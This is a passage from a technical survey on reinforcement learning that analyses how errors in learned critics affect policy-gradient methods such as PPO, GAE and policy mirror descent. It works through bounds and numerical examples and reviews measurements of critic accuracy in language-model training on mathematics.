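For example, take two equally common prompts, each with two equally likely first moves, A and B, and a policy whose single parameter raises the probability of A equally on both prompts. Suppose A has a true advantage of +0.3 on one prompt and −0.1 on the other. A compatible critic also has a single weight, so it must give A the same advantage on both prompts. The best fit is +0.1, which is off by 0.2 on both and has the wrong sign on the second. The gradient is still correct, because the policy's parameter affects both prompts equally and its gradient therefore depends only on the average advantage.

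The theorem covers only the direction of a small step, however, and following the gradient leads at best to a local optimum. The critic also needs one weight per policy parameter and must be completely refitted after every update. Still, in *Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Beyond Compatible Function Approximation*, Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025) trace most of the recent convergence proofs for restricted classes of policies back to this idea. They say these proofs in effect assume that each update comes close to the one an unrestricted policy would make.

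Konda and Tsitsiklis removed the need for a complete refit in *Actor-Critic Algorithms* (1999). Their method trains the critic and the policy at the same time but shrinks the policy's step size faster, so the policy eventually changes slowly enough for the critic to keep up. For example, if the step size at update k is 1/k^0.6 for the critic and 1/k for the policy, the policy's steps are about 250 times smaller after a million updates. For linear critics whose features include the compatible ones, they proved that the policy's gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero when λ = 1, and close to zero when λ is slightly lower. They did not prove that every update improves the policy or that the policy reaches the global optimum.

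### Value networks on simulated robots

TRPO and PPO come from deep reinforcement learning, where both the policy and the critic are neural networks. None of the results above covers that case. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured the critics' accuracy in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*. They trained both algorithms on Hopper, Walker2d and the harder Humanoid, three standard tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In each task, the policy controls a simulated body. The policy and the critic were small networks, each with two hidden layers of 64 units. Each round of training used 2,048 time steps, with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95.

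Konda and Tsitsiklis require the critic to learn faster than the policy, but here it did not. In the PPO runs, both networks made ten passes over each batch, and the critic had the lower learning rate on every task (on Humanoid, 0.0001 against the policy's 0.00025).

Ilyas and colleagues checked the critic's predictions on fresh data. The error was small and stable when measured against the kind of target the critic was trained on, but about 50% when measured against the returns, meaning the discounted rewards that actually followed. Both errors were small on the training data.

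The critic could fit its target and still miss the returns because the target was the critic's previous prediction plus the GAE estimate, so it was partly made of the critic's own output. Suppose the reward is a steady 1 per step, which makes the true value 100. With the settings above, observed rewards then contribute about 17 to the target and earlier predictions contribute the other 83, so errors in those predictions carry over into the target. This doesn't fully explain the failure, since the critic was also close to the returns on the training data, so it must also have generalised poorly to new states. Some of the 50% may come from chance variation in the returns, which even a perfect critic would not match one by one. Ilyas and colleagues leave the cause open and ask whether the failure is inevitable.

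An error in the critic carries over into the advantage. Hu and colleagues show that the bias of GAE is at most

(1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ)

times the critic's largest error. This factor is 1.99 for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0, 1.83 for the λ = 0.95 of the robot experiments, and 1 for λ = 1. If a state is worth 100 and the critic is off by 50, a bias of that order is likely to be far larger than the difference that a single action makes, although any part of it that is the same for all actions does less harm.

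The critics were still useful. Ilyas and colleagues repeatedly estimated the gradient for the same policy and measured how well the estimates agreed, using as the baseline either the learned critic, nothing, or a "true" value function fitted to five million state-action pairs from the current policy. The "true" value function made the estimates agree much better than the learned critic did. With the usual batch of about 2,000 samples, the learned critic seemed to improve agreement only slightly over no baseline, yet agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

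For Humanoid, the team also computed a near-exact gradient from ten million state-action pairs and compared it with gradients from batches of the usual size. The two were poorly correlated, with a correlation of zero or below in some cases, and the match got worse as training went on. The team then checked whether raising the surrogate objective, which TRPO and PPO maximise, raises the true reward. It did early in training, but later it often lowered the reward. Larger batches mostly fixed this for TRPO, but the mismatch remained for PPO. Both findings mix the critic's error with sampling noise, so they are weaker evidence about the critic than the 50% figure. But they do show that the agents kept improving in runs that were far from meeting the conditions of the improvement theorems.

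Marchesini and Amato (2023) report in *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* that value networks get stuck in local optima and fit the actual returns poorly. They create a population of randomly perturbed copies of the critic and search among them for a better fit. On common continuous control benchmarks, this led to faster learning and higher final returns, so the critic's inaccuracy had hurt performance.

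### What approximate policy iteration charges for an error

Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1996) gives the standard formula for how much errors in value estimates can worsen a policy. It applies to policy iteration with an estimated value function, where every estimate is within ε of the true value and each update picks the action that looks best according to those estimates.

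1. The estimate for the chosen action may be too high by γε, and the estimate for the truly best action too low by the same amount. So the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to 2γε.
2. The new policy may make such a mistake at every step. Added up with discounting, the mistakes can make it worse than the old policy by up to 2γε/(1 − γ).
3. Let e be the current policy's distance from the optimum in its worst state. An exact update would reduce this to γe. The errors add 2γε for the mistake made now and up to γ · 2γε/(1 − γ) for later ones, which together come to 2γε/(1 − γ).

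After many updates, the distance therefore settles at or below the value that solves e = γe + 2γε/(1 − γ):

e = 2γε / (1 − γ)²

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from mistakes that add up over the steps of a task, and the other from mistakes that add up over successive updates. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 990. If the total reward is at most 1, no policy can be more than 1 below the optimum, so the bound is useless. For the bound to fall to 0.1, the critic would have to be accurate to about 0.000005 in every state.

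Most training on mathematical problems uses γ = 1, which makes the formula divide by zero. For answers of at most T tokens, the same argument gives a bound of εT(T + 1), where ε is now the largest error in the action values. With 500 tokens and ε = 0.05, the bound is 12,525, which is too large to be informative. If the whole answer counts as one action, T is 1 and we get an informative bound of 2ε = 0.1.

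The squared factor also appears when the errors come from an inexact simulator rather than a critic, a case considered in *Value Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning* (Jia and Lan, 2026). If the simulator's next-state probabilities for each state and action are off by at most τ in total, a policy trained in it can fall short of the optimum by an amount of order τ/(1 − γ)².

These figures are worst cases because the proof assumes the largest possible error in every state and every round of training, always in the harmful direction. Real critics are unlikely to be wrong in such a coordinated way. Much of the later work tries to count only the errors that do damage.

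### The error floor of policy mirror descent

Policy mirror descent goes only part of the way towards the action that looks best, and we might expect this caution to limit the damage from a bad critic. In the long run it doesn't. Arda and Eryilmaz prove that the distance from the optimum shrinks geometrically until it reaches a floor, and that the floor does not depend on the step size. It depends on two averages, written here for rewards instead of costs:

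A = | average over the new policy's states of Σ_a [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] · [Q̂(s, a) − Q_old(s, a)] |

B = | average over the optimal policy's states of Σ_a [π_old(a | s) − π_best(a | s)] · [Q̂(s, a) − Q_old(s, a)] |

The sum in A is the term that can break the proof of monotonic improvement when an estimate replaces the true action value. B measures how far the critic misjudges the gain from switching to the optimal policy. If A and B never exceed Ā and B̄, the floor is at most

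χ · Ā + B̄

where χ bounds how many times more often the optimal policy visits a state than the current policy does. To reach the floor at this geometric rate, the step size must keep growing, and doubling it at every update is enough. With a constant step size the method approaches the same floor more slowly.

In the earlier two-action example, a critic that never corrects its swapped estimates leaves the policy 0.1 below the best, and a smaller step size only delays this.

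With discounting, the same steps give (χĀ + B̄)/(1 − γ). If we know only that every action value is accurate to within ε, then A and B can each be as large as 2ε, and the floor is 2ε(χ + 1)/(1 − γ). For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the floor is 20 when χ = 1 and 1,010 when χ = 100. A χ of 100 is possible at this discount factor even with well-chosen starting states, and the resulting floor is about as bad as the bound for policy iteration.

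So the gain has to come from A and B being much smaller than 2ε. Both are averages over states, so a large error in a state that neither policy visits doesn't affect them. They take the absolute value only after averaging, so an overestimate in one state can also cancel an underestimate in another. For linear critics, Arda and Eryilmaz can therefore work with the mean squared error, which is much closer than the largest error to what a critic's training minimises. However, they assume a finite problem in which every policy keeps visiting every state.

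Some recent theory still assumes a bound on the critic's worst-case error. In *An Analysis of Mirror-Descent Soft Actor-Critic*, Zorba and Valko (2026) study a popular algorithm for continuous control and assume that the critic's error stays within a fixed bound for every state and action. They argue that this holds in many practical implementations if the policy is frozen long enough while a sufficiently flexible critic trains. The robot experiments did not freeze the policy in this way, and their critics were off by half.

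The error floor in a theorem can also be higher than the error the method actually reaches. Sherman and colleagues describe a small problem in which the available policies are too restricted for the ideal update. An earlier theorem leaves a floor of at least 10/(1 − γ) in this problem, although no policy can be worse than the optimum by more than 1/(1 − γ). Their own analysis proves that policy mirror descent converges to the best available policy, so the high floor came from the older method of proof.

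Their general theorem also allows for inexact updates and critics, but the amount that errors add to the bound then grows as training continues. With the squared Euclidean distance as the penalty and an error of ε_stat, this amount includes a term proportional to k^(1/6) · √ε_stat after k updates. The term is ten times as large after a million updates as after one. If the critic never improves, the guarantee is therefore strongest after some finite number of updates and then weakens.

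### A critic that is always one step behind

All these bounds take the critic's error as given, but in practice the critic keeps learning while the policy changes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Regularized Policy Mirror Descent with One-Step TD Updates*, analyse both processes together. Their critic makes one TD update per policy update and is never refitted from scratch. For a finite discounted problem with exact averages in the TD update, they prove that the policy's value converges geometrically to the optimum, for any constant policy step size and any initial critic values. Unlike Konda and Tsitsiklis's result, this theorem does not require the policy to change ever more slowly relative to the critic.

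Accurate estimates are thus sufficient for convergence but not necessary. A critic can be badly wrong at first and lag behind the policy throughout, as long as its errors eventually shrink to zero. Without accurate estimates, however, an individual update is no longer guaranteed to improve the policy. Arbitrary initial values may rank the actions in the wrong order, in which case the first update makes the policy worse.

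The theorem has its own conditions. It applies to regularised problems, where the objective includes a penalty on the policy itself, such as a reward for keeping its choices random. The optimum it reaches is the optimum of that modified objective. When the critic learns from sampled data, Chen and colleagues need a number of steps that grows, up to logarithmic factors, like

1 / ( (1 − γ)⁵ · σ · ε )

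where ε is the remaining distance from the optimum and σ is the share of the data that goes to the least-visited pair of state and action. They keep track of the signs of the critic's errors, and this lets the cost grow only in proportion to 1/σ. But σ can never be larger than one divided by the number of such pairs. At γ = 0.99, the first factor alone contributes ten billion. So this is again a result about tables, with a much weaker demand on the critic.

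### Errors that average out over updates

The KL penalty in policy mirror descent has another benefit, which appears only over many updates. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, showed that the penalty implicitly averages the estimates from successive updates. The closed form of the update makes this easy to see. Each update multiplies the old probabilities by exp(η · Q̂), so after k updates

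π_k(a | s) ∝ π_0(a | s) · exp( η · [ Q̂_1(s, a) + … + Q̂_k(s, a) ] )

The policy depends on the sum of all k estimates so far, which is k times their average. Policy iteration instead uses only the latest estimate, so the full error in that estimate affects the policy.

Suppose the true values are again 0.6 and 0.5, the two actions start out equally likely, and η = 5. The first estimate is 0.4 and 0.7, so the update lowers the probability of the better action to 0.18 and the expected reward falls from 0.55 to 0.518. The second estimate is 0.8 and 0.3, which is wrong by the same amounts in the opposite direction. With the KL penalty, the two errors cancel, so the second update raises the probability to 0.73 and the expected reward to 0.573, the same as after two updates with the true values. Policy iteration would have moved entirely to the worse action and then entirely to the better one,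 and it would keep switching for as long as the errors kept alternating.

Vieillard and colleagues turn this into a bound for approximate value iteration, a method that improves the value estimates and the policy together. The bound depends on the size of the average error rather than the largest single error, and it grows with 1/(1 − γ) instead of its square. If the errors are independent, have a mean of zero and are typically 0.05 in size, their average is around 0.005 after 100 updates and keeps shrinking, but if the critic makes the same error of 0.05 every time, the average stays at 0.05. At γ = 0.99, the bound then allows a loss of about 5, ignoring constants. That is far below 990 but still too large when the total reward is at most 1.

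Whether a critic's errors cancel therefore depends on how they are related from one update to the next. *Geometric Value Iteration* (2021) points out that cancellation is guaranteed only under specific conditions, such as when each error averages zero whatever the earlier ones were. Equal weights are also a poor choice when errors differ in size, and errors are typically largest early in training. The paper proposes strengthening the KL penalty when errors are large, so that bad estimates move the policy less and get less weight in the average.

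Errors in neural network critics can persist across updates because training usually continues from the previous critic instead of starting afresh. In methods that store past experience, successive critics also learn from overlapping data. *StaQ* (2025) cites both as reasons to doubt that errors cancel in deep reinforcement learning. It tests this by training each new critic for 5,000 gradient steps on targets computed with the previous one, then comparing the largest error of the latest critic with that of a weighted average of recent critics. In the simple environments tested, the average became more accurate than the latest critic as training went on, so at least part of the error cancelled. Errors that the successive critics shared stayed in the average, and further updates would not have removed them.

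## Which errors in the advantage spoil an update, and which cancel out?

In the robot experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, critics that were off by about half still helped the agents to learn. One possible reason is that an update does not respond to every error in the advantage. Exact advantages are sufficient for the improvement proofs, but a weaker condition will do. To find it, we can split the estimate for an action a in state s into four parts:

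Â = A(s, a) + b(s) + e(s, a) + noise

The noise averages to zero over repeated estimates for the same state and action. The state-only offset b(s) is the average of the remaining error over the policy's actions. The rest is the action-dependent error e(s, a).

In the example of the sum from 1 to 100, "Pair" has a true advantage of +0.3 and "Add" has −0.1. Suppose the estimates average +0.4 and +0.2, so the errors are +0.1 and +0.3. The offset is the mean of these errors, weighted by how often the model picks each token, and equals 0.25. Subtracting it leaves action-dependent errors of −0.15 for "Pair" and +0.05 for "Add".

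### An offset cancels in the REINFORCE gradient

Averaged over the policy's actions, an offset contributes nothing to the gradient:

Σ_a π(a | s) · ∇ log π(a | s) · b(s) = b(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The first step uses π · ∇ log π = ∇π, and the second holds because the probabilities always add up to one. This property, baseline invariance, is why REINFORCE can subtract a baseline.

For example, suppose the policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of starting with "Pair". Then ∇ log π is 0.75 for "Pair" and −0.25 for "Add". With the true advantages, a sampled "Pair" contributes 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225 to the gradient and a sampled "Add" contributes −0.25 × −0.1 = 0.025, so their weighted mean is 0.075. If both advantage estimates are too high by 0.5, the contributions become 0.6 and −0.1, but their weighted mean is still 0.075.

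The offset does make the gradient noisier. In this example the variance is about 12 times as large, so estimating the gradient equally well takes about 12 times as many samples.

The cancellation also fails if b depends on the action the model picks, which can happen when the critic trains on a batch before the policy does. In the GAE paper, Schulman and colleagues therefore update the policy first, using the critic from before the current batch, and then train the critic. They describe an extreme case in which the critic trains first and completely overfits the batch. Every change in predicted value then matches the reward, so every δ is zero and the policy learns nothing from the batch.

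### An offset leaves the clipped update valid

Clipping makes the objective nonlinear in Â, but this does not imply that a state-only offset destroys the improvement guarantee. Hu and colleagues conclude that it does, referring to the offset that arises from applying group-relative advantages to single tokens. The counterargument below appears neither in their paper nor in *Mirror Learning*, but it requires only the definitions of mirror learning.

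Suppose that, for each state and action, Â has the mean A_old(s, a) + b(s). The rewriting that gave PPO's drift function works for estimates of either sign, so the objective in state s is the average of

r · Â − max(0, [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)] · Â)

over actions from the old policy and over the noise in Â. Since the new policy's probabilities add up to one, this equals

Σ_a π_new(a | s) · A_old(s, a) + b(s) − 𝔇(π_new | s)

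where 𝔇 is the average of the max(0, ·) term. The offset affects the two terms other than the advantage:

- As a separate term, b(s) is the same for every candidate policy, so it cannot affect which candidate scores highest.
- The offset also changes 𝔇, because Â appears inside the maximum. But 𝔇 still cannot be negative, and it is still zero while every ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Its value and slope at the old policy are therefore zero, as a drift function requires.

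At the old policy, the whole objective equals b(s). Any new policy that scores at least b(s) therefore has an average true advantage of at least 𝔇, which is at least zero. If this holds in every state, the expected reward cannot fall.

Like the original theorem, this result assumes that the update maximises the exact average rather than an estimate from samples, and that the policy can change in one state without changing in others. The last step requires only that the objective is no lower in any state, so it does not need exact maximisation.

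Hu and colleagues reach the opposite result because they count the offset as part of the drift, which makes the drift at the old policy −b(s) instead of zero. But the improvement proof depends only on the difference in drift between the new and old policies, and −b(s) cancels because it appears in both. Kuba and colleagues rely on the same cancellation when they replace Q with A in the objective.

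Hu and colleagues also give a numerical counterexample. In one state, a good action has a true advantage of 2 and a bad one has −5, and an offset of 10 raises the estimates to 12 and 5. The clipped objective for the bad action alone now rewards raising its probability by 20%, so they conclude that the update makes the policy worse. But the two actions' probabilities must add up to one, so they cannot both become more likely.

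Since advantages average zero, the old probabilities must be 5/7 for the good action and 2/7 (0.286) for the bad one. Maximising the full objective with ε = 0.2 then gives:

| Offset | New probability of the bad action | Average true advantage of the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Anything from 0 to 0.143 | 1 to 2 |
| +10 | 0.143 | 1 |
| −10 | 0.229 | 0.4 |

With an offset of 10, the update halves the probability of the bad action. The offset affects how far the policy moves, but the policy improves in every row. The smallest gain, 0.4, equals the gain of the best policy whose ratios both lie between 0.8 and 1.2. No offset can reduce the gain below 0.4, because that policy has zero drift at every offset.

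In another appendix, Hu and colleagues argue that subtracting the batch mean from every estimate leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting a mean adds an offset, so the two appendices contradict each other. The table shows that each is partly right, since an offset can change which policy scores highest but cannot make the exact update harmful.

### Noise is harmless on average but not in a single batch

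REINFORCE multiplies Â by a factor that depends only on the state and the action, so zero-mean noise cancels out of the expected gradient. In the exact clipped update, noise increases the drift because the maximum prevents large positive and negative values from cancelling.

Suppose the estimate is the final score minus the true value of the prompt, so it is +0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. With noise-free advantages, every probability of "Pair" from 0.4 to 1 maximised PPO's objective. With these noisy estimates, only probabilities from 0.30 to 0.40 maximise it, and the objective falls above 0.40. The exact update still improves the policy but changes it less.

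A real update averages over a limited batch, so the offset may not cancel. With the estimates that are too high by 0.5, a REINFORCE update on four sampled answers gets +0.6 from each answer that begins with "Pair" and −0.1 from each that begins with "Add". The update goes the wrong way if all four begin with "Add", which has a probability of 0.75⁴, or 32%. With 64 answers, it goes the wrong way if fewer than ten begin with "Pair", which has a probability of about 2.5%. Without the offset, both contributions are positive, so no batch can produce an update in the wrong direction.

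Clipping can make this worse. Suppose the batch contains a single answer to the prompt and the update moves the policy just far enough to reach the maximum of the clipped objective. With an offset of +0.5, both estimates are positive, so the update raises the probability of whichever token it happens to see:

- A quarter of the time it sees "Pair", raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.30 and gains 0.02.
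- Three quarters of the time it sees "Add", raises its probability from 0.75 to 0.90 and loses 0.06.

The expected reward falls by 0.04 on average, because the update reinforces "Add" merely for being common. With the true advantages, the same procedure raises it by 0.05 on average. So clipping can break baseline invariance, as Hu and colleagues say, but the damage comes from maximising over too few samples. This matters for language models because most partial texts occur only once in a batch, so the offsets cancel only to the extent that the network treats similar texts alike.

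Smaller steps restore some of the protection. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, treat PPO as a series of gradient steps instead of a full maximisation. The first step after collecting new answers follows the ordinary policy gradient, to which baseline invariance applies. Later steps reuse the same answers, and Döring and colleagues prove that, with exact advantages, the error in their direction is at most proportional to the distance from the old parameters. (Their version ignores a sample once its ratio leaves the clipping range, whatever the sign of its advantage, which differs slightly from PPO.)

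When the advantages are estimates, their bias adds an error to the gradient that larger batches do not remove. Döring and colleagues measure this bias by its largest error across all states and actions. This measure treats an error of 0.2 shared by all actions as being as serious as an error of 0.2 that depends on the action, so their bound can greatly overstate the harm.

### Errors that differ between actions

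An action-dependent error survives averaging, but not every such error makes the policy worse. Policy mirror descent with a KL penalty offers a simple test. For any update, the change in the average true value of the actions in a state is

Σ_a [π_new(a | s) − π_old(a | s)] · Q_old(s, a) = covariance of r and Q_old

with actions drawn from the old policy and r again the probability ratio. Mirror descent makes r proportional to exp(η · Q̂), so r is larger for actions with higher estimates. If the estimates rank the actions correctly, r and the true values rise together and the covariance cannot be negative. Estimates that have the right order in every state therefore guarantee improvement at any step size, however wrong the numbers are.

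An update can improve the policy even when the critic ranks some actions in the wrong order. When η is small, the gain is about η times the covariance of Q̂ and Q_old. For example, if three equally likely actions have true advantages of +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2, and the critic swaps the last two values, the covariance falls from 0.0467 to 0.0433, so the update keeps 93% of its gain. The policy gets worse only when the errors make the covariance negative, as the swapped estimates did in the earlier two-action example.

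A large error can be harmless if it is the same for every action, while a small one can do damage when the actions are nearly equal in value. If two tokens differ by 0.01 in true value, an error of 0.02 in the wrong direction in that difference reverses their ranking. A critic's overall error is a poor guide to this damage because it combines the error that actions share with the error that differs between them.

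### How GAE turns the critic's errors into advantage errors

GAE combines the critic's predictions in a fixed way, so we can work out how much of its bias depends on the action. Hu and colleagues derive the formula in Appendix C of *SeeUPO*. Let ε(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the critic's error in state s, and let s_t and a_t be the state and action at step t.

1. Replacing V̂ with V + ε in the one-step change δ(t) gives the change in true value plus γ · ε(s_{t+1}) − ε(s_t).
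2. Given the action, the present change in true value averages A(s_t, a_t). The later changes average zero, as a policy's advantages over its own actions always do.
3. The error at the current state appears once, with weight −1. The error m steps later appears twice: with weight γ · (γλ)^(m−1) as the end of one change, and with weight −(γλ)^m as the start of the next. These add up to (1 − λ) · γ^m · λ^(m−1).

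The bias is therefore

−ε(s_t) + (1 − λ) · Σ_{m≥1} γ^m · λ^(m−1) · E[ ε(s_{t+m}) | s_t, a_t ]

The term −ε(s_t) is the same for every action, so it is an offset. Only the sum can depend on the action, because the action influences which states come later. At λ = 1 the sum vanishes, so even a very inaccurate critic causes only an offset.

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the earlier bound on GAE's bias is 1.83 times the critic's largest error. The critic's error at the current state contributes 1 to this factor, and its errors at later states contribute 0.83. More than half of the bound therefore comes from the current-state error, which cancels in the expected gradient.

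Su, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping*, build this cancellation into a convergence theorem. For tasks of at most H steps, they multiply the critic's error by

γ(1 − λ) · [ 1 + γλ + … + (γλ)^(H−2) ]

which comes from the later states alone and is zero at λ = 1. But the theorem bounds the size of the policy's gradient during training and does not promise that each update is an improvement. It also assumes that the critic is able to represent the true values.

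Even at λ = 1, their bound includes an error floor with three terms, which come from limited batches, changes in the policy while it reuses a batch, and clipping. All three terms grow with the square of the largest advantage estimate, so an offset that cancels on average can still weaken the guarantee for finite batches. In the counterexample of Hu and colleagues, the offset raises the largest estimate from 5 to 12, which would make the floor almost six times as high.

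### What λ = 0.95 means for a long answer

For a language model with γ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, GAE simplifies. If the reward arrives k steps after the current token, then

Â(t) = λ^k · R + (1 − λ) · [ V̂(s_{t+1}) + λ · V̂(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(k−1) · V̂(s_{t+k}) ] − V̂(s_t)

The weights on the reward and on the critic's predictions for later tokens add up to one. With λ = 0.95 and k = 100, the reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the predictions have the other 99.4%, about half of it on the next 14 tokens. Whether the answer is right or wrong therefore changes this token's estimated advantage directly by only about 0.006. Any other effect of the outcome on the estimate comes through the critic's predictions.

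This table gives the weight of the final reward for other distances and values of λ:

| Steps before the end | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.999 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 500 | Under a billionth | 0.7% | 61% | 100% |
| 30,000 | Under a billionth | Under a billionth | Under a billionth | 100% |

On a long answer, λ = 0.95 protects against the critic's errors only slightly better than λ = 0. With γ = 1, Su and colleagues' multiplier is 1 − λ^(H−1). For an answer of 100 tokens (H = 100), it is 1 at λ = 0 and 0.994 at λ = 0.95.

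The harm depends on how the critic's errors vary. If the critic overestimates by 0.2 at every state before the answer ends, the errors at the current and later states almost cancel, leaving a bias of about −0.001 when k = 100, which would be harmless even without baseline invariance.

But suppose the critic judges the prompt correctly, underrates texts that begin with "Pair" by 0.2 and overrates those that begin with "Add" by 0.25. If these errors persist on average until the final score arrives 100 steps later, the estimated gap between the two tokens is

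0.4 − 0.45 × (1 − λ¹⁰⁰)

At λ = 0.95 the gap is about −0.05, so GAE ranks "Add" above "Pair" and the expected update makes the model worse. At λ = 0.99 the gap is +0.11, which has the right sign but is less than a third of its true size. At λ = 1 the gap is 0.4, its true value.

### The price of λ = 1 is variance

With λ = 1, each token's estimate includes all the randomness in the rest of the answer. If the chance of success is about one half, the final score has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is 50 times a true token advantage of 0.01.

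An accurate critic removes most of this noise. Suppose the critic is exact, 500 steps remain, and each one adds the same variance to the chance of success. The standard deviation of the estimate is then about 0.07 at λ = 0.95 and 0.5 at λ = 1, so λ = 1 requires about 54 times as many samples for the same precision. At λ = 0 the estimate has no noise.

In simulated control experiments, Schulman and colleagues usually got the best results with λ between these extremes. When balancing a pole on a cart, the policy improved fastest with λ between 0.92 and 0.98. For a two-legged robot learning to walk, the best range was 0.96 to 0.99. They found that λ = 0 caused too much bias and performed poorly. When the robot was learning to stand up, λ = 0.96 and λ = 1 did about equally well.

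These values do not carry over directly to language models. Schulman and colleagues note that GAE largely ignores effects that take much longer than 1/(1 − γλ) steps to appear, which is 17 steps for γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. Their walking robots earned a reward at every step, mainly for forward speed, so even this short window contained real rewards. For a language model with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, the window is 20 tokens and, except near the end of the answer, contains only the critic's predictions.

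## How accurate are the critics of language models?

On a long answer with λ = 0.95, nearly all of a token's estimated advantage comes from the critic's predictions, so their accuracy matters a lot. This accuracy is unusually easy to measure for language models. A partial answer is just text, so researchers can have the policy finish it many times. The fraction of completions that are correct approximates the partial answer's true value.

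### Measurements on mathematics

Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics from PPO training in this way. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, which they trained on MATH, a set of competition problems. They sampled 256 continuations from each reasoning step, which gives a standard error of at most 0.03.

A prediction counted as correct if it fell within 0.05 of the sampled estimate. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. Since the estimates are noisy, even a perfect critic would score only about 90% on states with a true value of 0.5. But noise of this size can't explain the worst errors. The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never led to a right answer, and low values to ones that almost always did.

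The critic was even worse at ranking steps. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, its accuracy stayed near the 20% expected from guessing. Estimates from a few fresh continuations identified the best step with high accuracy, so the steps were not too similar to tell apart. The critic's errors also grew from the beginning of a solution to the end.

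DeepSeekMath 7B is a small model from 2024, and its answers in these runs were at most 1,024 tokens long. Measurements on newer models, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens, show the same weakness.

*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO and estimated the true value at nine points in each answer, using 128 continuations per point. Between consecutive points, the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as this estimate 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint evaluated and 45.91% at the last, which is worse than guessing. In one answer, the model followed a correct step with the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

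When the true change is tiny, the sampled estimate may have the wrong sign, which pulls any critic's score towards 50%. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the test on changes larger than the estimated noise, using a critic trained on a fixed policy, and the critic still scored only 51.2%.

*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 256 continuations to test a critic for Qwen3-8B after 250 steps of PPO. The critic's mean squared error generally grew along the answer and reached about 0.15 at the last point tested. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. The paper also compared partial answers to the same prompt, leaving out sets whose values were too close to separate. Near the end of the answers, the critic scored about 15% at picking the best one, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For the two kinds of step that made up about 90%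 of the reasoning, changes in the critic's predictions were almost uncorrelated with changes in the true value.

The critic does learn something, however. In about 78% of pairs, it gave a higher value near the end of an answer to the partial answer that went on to succeed than to the one that went on to fail. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with Qwen3-4B-Base. During training, the critic became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. The predictions stayed nearly flat while the true values often jumped from one point to the next, an effect the paper calls value flattening.

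A critic that predicts the same value throughout an answer provides something close to the baseline a critic-free method uses, which is the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on answers from a fixed Qwen2.5-1.5B policy and tested it on about 5,000 partial answers to mathematics problems. On problems it had not seen, the critic's average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 for the mean score of 40 answers to the same prompt, which ignores the partial answer. Both figures include noise from the reference values, each estimated from only 20 continuations. But the critic's predictions were also nearly identical to the group means, so it had learned roughly how hard each problem was and little else.

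### Why a high explained variance can mislead

Kazemnejad and colleagues also checked whether their critics were simply undertrained. They used a standard measure called explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the true values)

A perfect critic scores 1, and one that always predicts the overall mean scores 0. A critic that does worse than predicting the mean scores below 0, with no lower limit. The PPO critics in one paper scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which the paper treats as a sign of a well-trained critic. Yet for most of training, these critics could barely rank five possible next steps.

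These findings are compatible because most of the variance can come from differences between prompts. Here is an invented example:

- Half the prompts are easy, with a success rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a success rate of 0.1. The variance between prompts is 0.16.
- Within a prompt, the values after different steps have a standard deviation of 0.05, which adds a variance of 0.0025.
- The critic's errors have a variance of 0.02 and are independent from state to state.

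The explained variance is 1 − 0.02/0.1625, or about 0.88. Now let the critic choose between two next steps. Their true values differ by an amount with a standard deviation of about 0.07, while the difference between the critic's two errors has a standard deviation of 0.20. If both follow normal distributions, the critic picks the better step with probability

1/2 + arctan(0.07 / 0.20) / π ≈ 61%

With five steps to choose from, it finds the best one about 33% of the time.

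A critic that ignores the steps and always predicts the prompt's average success rate would score even higher, with a squared error of 0.0025 and an explained variance of 0.98. But it gives every step the same value, so it can identify the best one only by chance.

Many papers calculate explained variance from the final scores instead of the true values, because the scores are available during training at no extra cost. This gives lower numbers, since even a perfect critic can't predict luck. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, derive the relationship:

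explained variance = (variance of true values − variance of critic errors) / (variance of true values + variance due to luck)

In the example, the variance due to luck is 0.0875. The critic that scored 0.88 against the true values scores 0.57 against the final scores, and a perfect critic would score 0.65. Liang and colleagues report 0.446 for PPO's critic on Qwen3-4B and 0.564 on Qwen3-8B. These figures are measured against the final scores, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.7 to 0.9 from Kazemnejad and colleagues. This version of the measure also uses the variance of the errors, so an error shared equally by every estimate does not affect it.

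When λ = 1, the advantage estimate is the final score minus the critic's prediction. Explained variance therefore measures how much the critic reduces the variance of the advantage, as *Le Critique* (2026) points out. Pan and colleagues prove that the critic reduces this variance, compared with a constant baseline, exactly when explained variance is positive.

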